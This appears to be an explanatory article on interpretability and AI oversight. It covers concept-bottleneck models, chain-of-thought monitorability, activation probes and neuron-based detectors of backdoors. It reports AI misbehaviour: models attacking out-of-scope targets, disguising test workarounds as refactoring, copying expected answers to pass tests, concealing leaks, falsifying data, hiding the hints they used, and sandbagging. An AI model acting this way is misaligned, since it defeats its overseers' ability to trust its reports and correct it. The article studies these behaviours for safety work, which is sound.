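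Leakage can make a concept bottleneck appear not to reduce accuracy. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as any accuracy above the maximum that the true concepts allow. If they allow 80% and the model reaches 88%, the extra eight points come from information that the explanation leaves out. Correcting a concept can then make the prediction worse. For example, changing the score for "young" from 0.91 to 1 makes it more accurate as a label but erases the information about the team that the score also carried.

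### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

The company Guide Labs has applied this design to a language model with 8 billion parameters, Steerling-8B. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how an automated system labeled more than a trillion tokens of training text with over 33,000 concepts, such as "Mediterranean cuisine". Just before the output, the model replaces its internal activations with the sum

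named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder.

The model learns the unnamed concepts on its own to represent what the named ones miss. The last step is a weighted sum, so the score of every possible next token splits exactly into contributions from the three parts. To limit leakage, training sometimes replaces the model's concept scores with the correct labels.

On average, concepts account for 87.6% of the size of these contributions, but that figure includes unnamed concepts. Suppose named concepts add 3 to a token's score, unnamed concepts add 2 and the remainder adds 0.7. Concepts then account for 5/5.7, or about 88%, but named concepts account for only 3/5.7, or about 53%. A model that made every prediction through unnamed concepts would score 100% on this measure.

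Guide Labs' account of the performance penalty has changed. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) announced the approach in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, writing that it worked "without sacrificing performance". Madsen and colleagues instead report a small, fixed penalty. They trained smaller models with and without the concept module, across a thousandfold range of computing power. For models that generate one token at a time, the best loss fell in proportion to C^−0.060 without the module and C^−0.070 with it, where C is the computing power. These exponents imply that the penalty shrinks as models grow, but Madsen and colleagues suspect that this is partly an artifact, because the concept module makes up about 89% of the smallest models but only 4% of Steerling-8B. The experiments are good evidence that the penalty doesn't grow over this range, but they don't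 give a reliable estimate of its size at 8 billion parameters.

Guide Labs' summary of the work, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), gives the full-sized model's average scores on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

| Model | Training compute, relative to Steerling-8B | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 |
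| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 |

Steerling-8B scores about six points below the average of the other six. It beats two models that used twice as much computing power but trails a third, LLaDA, by ten points. LLaDA is the closest match in design, since both are diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens instead of always writing from left to right. These models come from different developers and learned from different text, so we can't tell from the table how much the concept module affects the score. Measuring its effect would require an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without the module, trained on the same data.

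A forum post about the model, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training concept scores to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the named concepts had no effect on its decisions. Each concept's contribution is part of the token's score, which partly answers the objection, but the name may still not fit the concept. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labeled "sports" that also carries information about gender. A language model rated how well a sample of concept names matched the words those concepts promote, and the average was 3.77 out of 5.

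Everything before the concept module is an ordinary transformer. If Steerling-8B completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the module might show that a concept for Texas had raised the score for "Austin", but not how the model got from Dallas to Texas. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

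## Reading language models that are already in use

Guide Labs designed Steerling-8B so that people could read its last step. Most language models in wide use have no readable step like this, and they are far too large for anyone to simulate. When one of them spends hours on a programming task, its developer still has to find out whether it followed instructions or cheated. The developer can watch what the model does, read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers), or measure its internal activations.

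Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In *Loss of Oversight*, they divide oversight of a model into auditing it before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. People can't read everything a deployed model writes. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one AI model review another's actions and reasoning.

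### Reasoning that is useful but not faithful

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of calculation steps before it produces the next token. If a problem needs more steps, the model can write down an intermediate result and use it when it produces later tokens. The written reasoning is then part of the calculation, unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of how it added 36 and 59, which came after the answer. But if the model can solve a problem without writing out intermediate results, it may reach its answer one way and write out another.

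Text like that can still be informative. Suppose a programming agent trying to make some tests pass writes that it will copy the expected answers into the program because a real fix would take too long. The reason may be false, but a reader still knows to look for copied answers. Researchers therefore distinguish faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well someone can tell what a model did, or will do, from its reasoning and outputs.

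In AISI's simulated cybersecurity exercises, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, sometimes attacked targets outside the permitted scope. AISI examined a set of runs in which this was especially likely, and Astra's reasoning discussed the scope in all of them, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Reading the reasoning therefore showed that Astra had not simply overlooked the limits. The reasoning also often raised the possibility that the exercise was simulated, and AISI could not tell how far this had influenced Astra's actions.

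### Do models mention the hints they use?

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One kind of hint was a statement that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, and another was an answer in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the suggested answer, it had probably used the hint, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. They corrected for switches that would have happened by chance.

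Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. A monitor that relied on Claude to mention such influences would have missed three out of four. Claude's reasoning was longer when it left out the hint, averaging about 2,060 tokens compared with about 1,440 when it mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded correct answers made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the share of hints mentioned leveled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one.

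A hint makes a question easy, so the model has little need to write down how it used the hint. The test is good evidence that a monitor can't rule out an influence on the answer just because the written reasoning doesn't mention it. It is weaker evidence about long tasks, where the model may need to rely on the steps it has written down.

### Why GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

OpenAI measured Astra with a broader set of tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by Guan and colleagues at the company. A second model, the monitor, answers a question about what Astra did. The tests come in three kinds:

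- Researchers change something, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer.
- Astra solves a problem that has only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps it took.
- The monitor has to predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether a program cheats.

The score combines the true positive rate (TPR), the share of real cases that the monitor catches, with the true negative rate (TNR), the share of other cases that it correctly clears. In its simplest form, the score is

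g-mean² = TPR × TNR.

A monitor that catches 80% of cheating programs and clears 90% of honest ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches every cheating program but clears no honest ones, so it scores 0. Flagging programs by coin toss scores 0.25.

OpenAI compared Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests where nobody encouraged either model to hide anything.

| What the monitor could read | Astra's average score compared with Sol's |
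|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths, but the gap narrows when the reasoning is longer |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Reasoning, actions and outputs | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the fall in the top row came from Astra writing less. At medium reasoning effort, its reasoning was much shorter than Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty, and Astra scored lower on almost every test. When OpenAI compared only reasoning of similar length, several of the gaps largely closed. But a monitor in use has to work with whatever the model writes, so this comparison doesn't help it.

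On two tests, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote as much as Sol. In one, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but its reasoning gave seemingly independent grounds for them. Its final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed that clue. In the other, a set of impossible programming tasks, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code reorganization, while Sol more openly called it a way around the rule. OpenAI does not take this as proof that Astra was deliberately hiding anything.

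The scores for actions also need careful interpretation. Part of Astra's advantage came from a task in which both models leaked confidential figures and Astra concealed the leak less skillfully. Some of the other differences came from mistakes by the monitor or disagreements with the grader.

Monitors that could read the model's reasoning still did much better than those that saw only its actions. A highly destructive action is often obvious without reading the reasoning. But if a model does poor work on a piece of safety research, its actions alone may not show whether it was unable to do better or deliberately held back.

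Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. AISI's tests suggest that models may now manage tasks about ten times as long this way. OpenAI has no plans to offer a setting that switches the reasoning off, but a model with this ability could misbehave in more complicated ways without writing anything about it. Anthropic also reported in 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves more problems without writing out its reasoning.

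In December, AISI reported from its own tests that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that the company's ability to rely on written reasoning is "progressively diminishing". Anthropic's interpretability team gave the same worry as one of its reasons for turning to more urgent safety work.

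OpenAI released Astra anyway, because in its tests the model broke fewer safety rules than Sol. It also said it would not let monitoring decline further beyond some limit unless it had new ways to show that good behavior in tests carries over to other situations.

### The monitorability tax

Developers can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor by using more computing power. Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning was generally more monitorable, and that a small model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly. The small model is easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power in total to produce answers of the same quality. OpenAI calls this extra computation the monitorability tax.

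Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters does a task in 1,000 tokens, and a model with 20 billion parameters needs 8,000 tokens to do it equally well. At two operations per parameter for each token, the larger model uses about 200 trillion operations and the smaller one about 320 trillion, a tax of 60%. If the smaller model needed only 5,000 tokens, both would use the same amount of computation.

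The answers here are as good as before, but they cost more to produce. In earlier comparisons, such as the one between a scorecard and a neural network, the drawback was a loss of accuracy. The extra expense doesn't give the user a readable model, and the longer reasoning may still leave things out.

Developers may also have to give up a useful training method to keep a model's reasoning readable. Process supervision rewards individual steps of the reasoning as well as the final answer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that this might make models safer, but may mean training the chain of thought directly, which could make it a worse guide to what the model is doing. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to write better-looking reasoning without changing its behavior. The forum describes readable reasoning as a fragile way to see inside a model, but accepts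 that the benefits of process supervision could outweigh the harm to it.

### Detectors that read activations

Some of what developers want to know about a model never appears in the text it writes. The safety organization Apollo Research tested whether Astra would falsify data in a simulated research task. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But in 41.1% of samples across Apollo's tests at a high reasoning setting, and 50.6% at the maximum setting, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. Apollo could not count cases where Astra suspected this without writing it down. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way.

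Activations can sometimes reveal what a model doesn't mention. The research digest *AI safety at the frontier* describes natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into readable descriptions. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they revealed that the model had recognized that it was being tested, though it hadn't said so. These descriptions are still post-hoc explanations, and they could be wrong even when they read well.

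The simplest activation detector is a probe. Developers collect passages that people have labeled, for example as harmful or harmless, and record the model's activations on each one. They then fit

p = σ(w·h + b),

where h is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of weights, b is a bias, σ is the sigmoid function and p is the estimated probability that the passage is harmful. This is ordinary logistic regression with activations as its inputs. Its formula is simple, but the inputs have no plain meaning, so a developer who gets a warning from a probe may have no idea what set it off.

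Probes take little extra compute because the model has already calculated the activations. The smallest Llama 3.1 model has 4,096 numbers in its residual stream for each token, so a probe on one layer needs about 8,000 operations per token. Running a separate 8-billion-parameter model on the same token takes about 16 billion operations.

A probe can also detect information that the model never uses, a limitation it shares with the network that identified hospitals from X-rays. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns researchers to be careful about what they conclude from finding information in a network's activations. This limitation matters little for a filter that only has to recognize dangerous requests, but an investigator who wants to know why a model misbehaved needs to know which information affected its actions.

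### Single neurons as detectors

A probe needs labeled examples, which may not exist for a new kind of misuse. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons already in a model could replace a probe without further training. A Claude agent or a simple search picked neurons that matched the kind of text they wanted to detect, based on the passages that activated each neuron most, automated descriptions of those passages, and the words that the neuron's contribution promoted, as shown by the J-lens.

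In open-weight models, these neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples, which are harder to interpret. Adding the same neurons' contributions to a model's activations changed its behavior about as well as trained methods did. This supports the view that the neurons' descriptions are at least partly correct.

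The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behavior. The researchers deliberately gave models flaws through further training, then compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. The flaws included backdoors, in which a particular trigger switches on different behavior, and emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly more widely. The comparison requires a version of the model from before the flaw appeared, which an auditor of a new model may not have. The auditor also can't be sure that there is anything to find.

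Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped to show how. The models did worse on test questions, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have thought the models safer than they were.

### Monitors in products and banks

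*AI safety at the frontier* (2026) reported in January that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both deployed activation monitors that use a probe first and send suspicious cases to a check that takes more compute. The probes worked well enough against attempts to get around a model's safeguards to be used in products, and they took a tiny fraction of the compute needed for a language model to read everything.

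Suppose 100 of a million messages are harmful, and a probe flags 95 of them along with 1% of the harmless ones. The probe then passes about 10,100 messages, or about 1% of the total, to a second check that takes more compute. Nearly all of these are false alarms, which the second check can clear. But the five harmful messages that the probe missed never reach the second check, so the whole system can catch at most 95.

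OpenAI mainly describes a monitor that reads text. The monitor checks Astra's reasoning, actions and outputs whenever the model uses tools, inside the company and in customer products. OpenAI says this takes significant computing power. The company is also investigating activation monitors as an alternative, partly because Astra's monitorability has declined.

Banks are also interested in this kind of monitoring. In the October 2026 podcast *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), two quantitative analysts at Barclays discuss their method for monitoring AI through its internal mechanisms. The podcast is evidence only of a published method, which is far from a monitor that a bank relies on for live decisions.

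### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses how likely its models are to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning by acting on aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic considers it unlikely that its models have strong abilities they have kept hidden, and very unlikely that they have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It bases the second claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately flawed training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behavior. If it is wrong, it expects monitoring and security to prevent some of the harm.

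*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) rates the overall risk as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report. Its listed limitations include the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

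The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR did not test the models itself for this purpose. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but Jurkovic and colleagues write that Anthropic made no redactions and that they did not change their conclusions. Their main reason for accepting the low rating will weaken as models become more capable. To justify the same rating for a much more capable model, Anthropic would need better evidence about what the model is trying to do, or safeguards that don't depend on knowing this.
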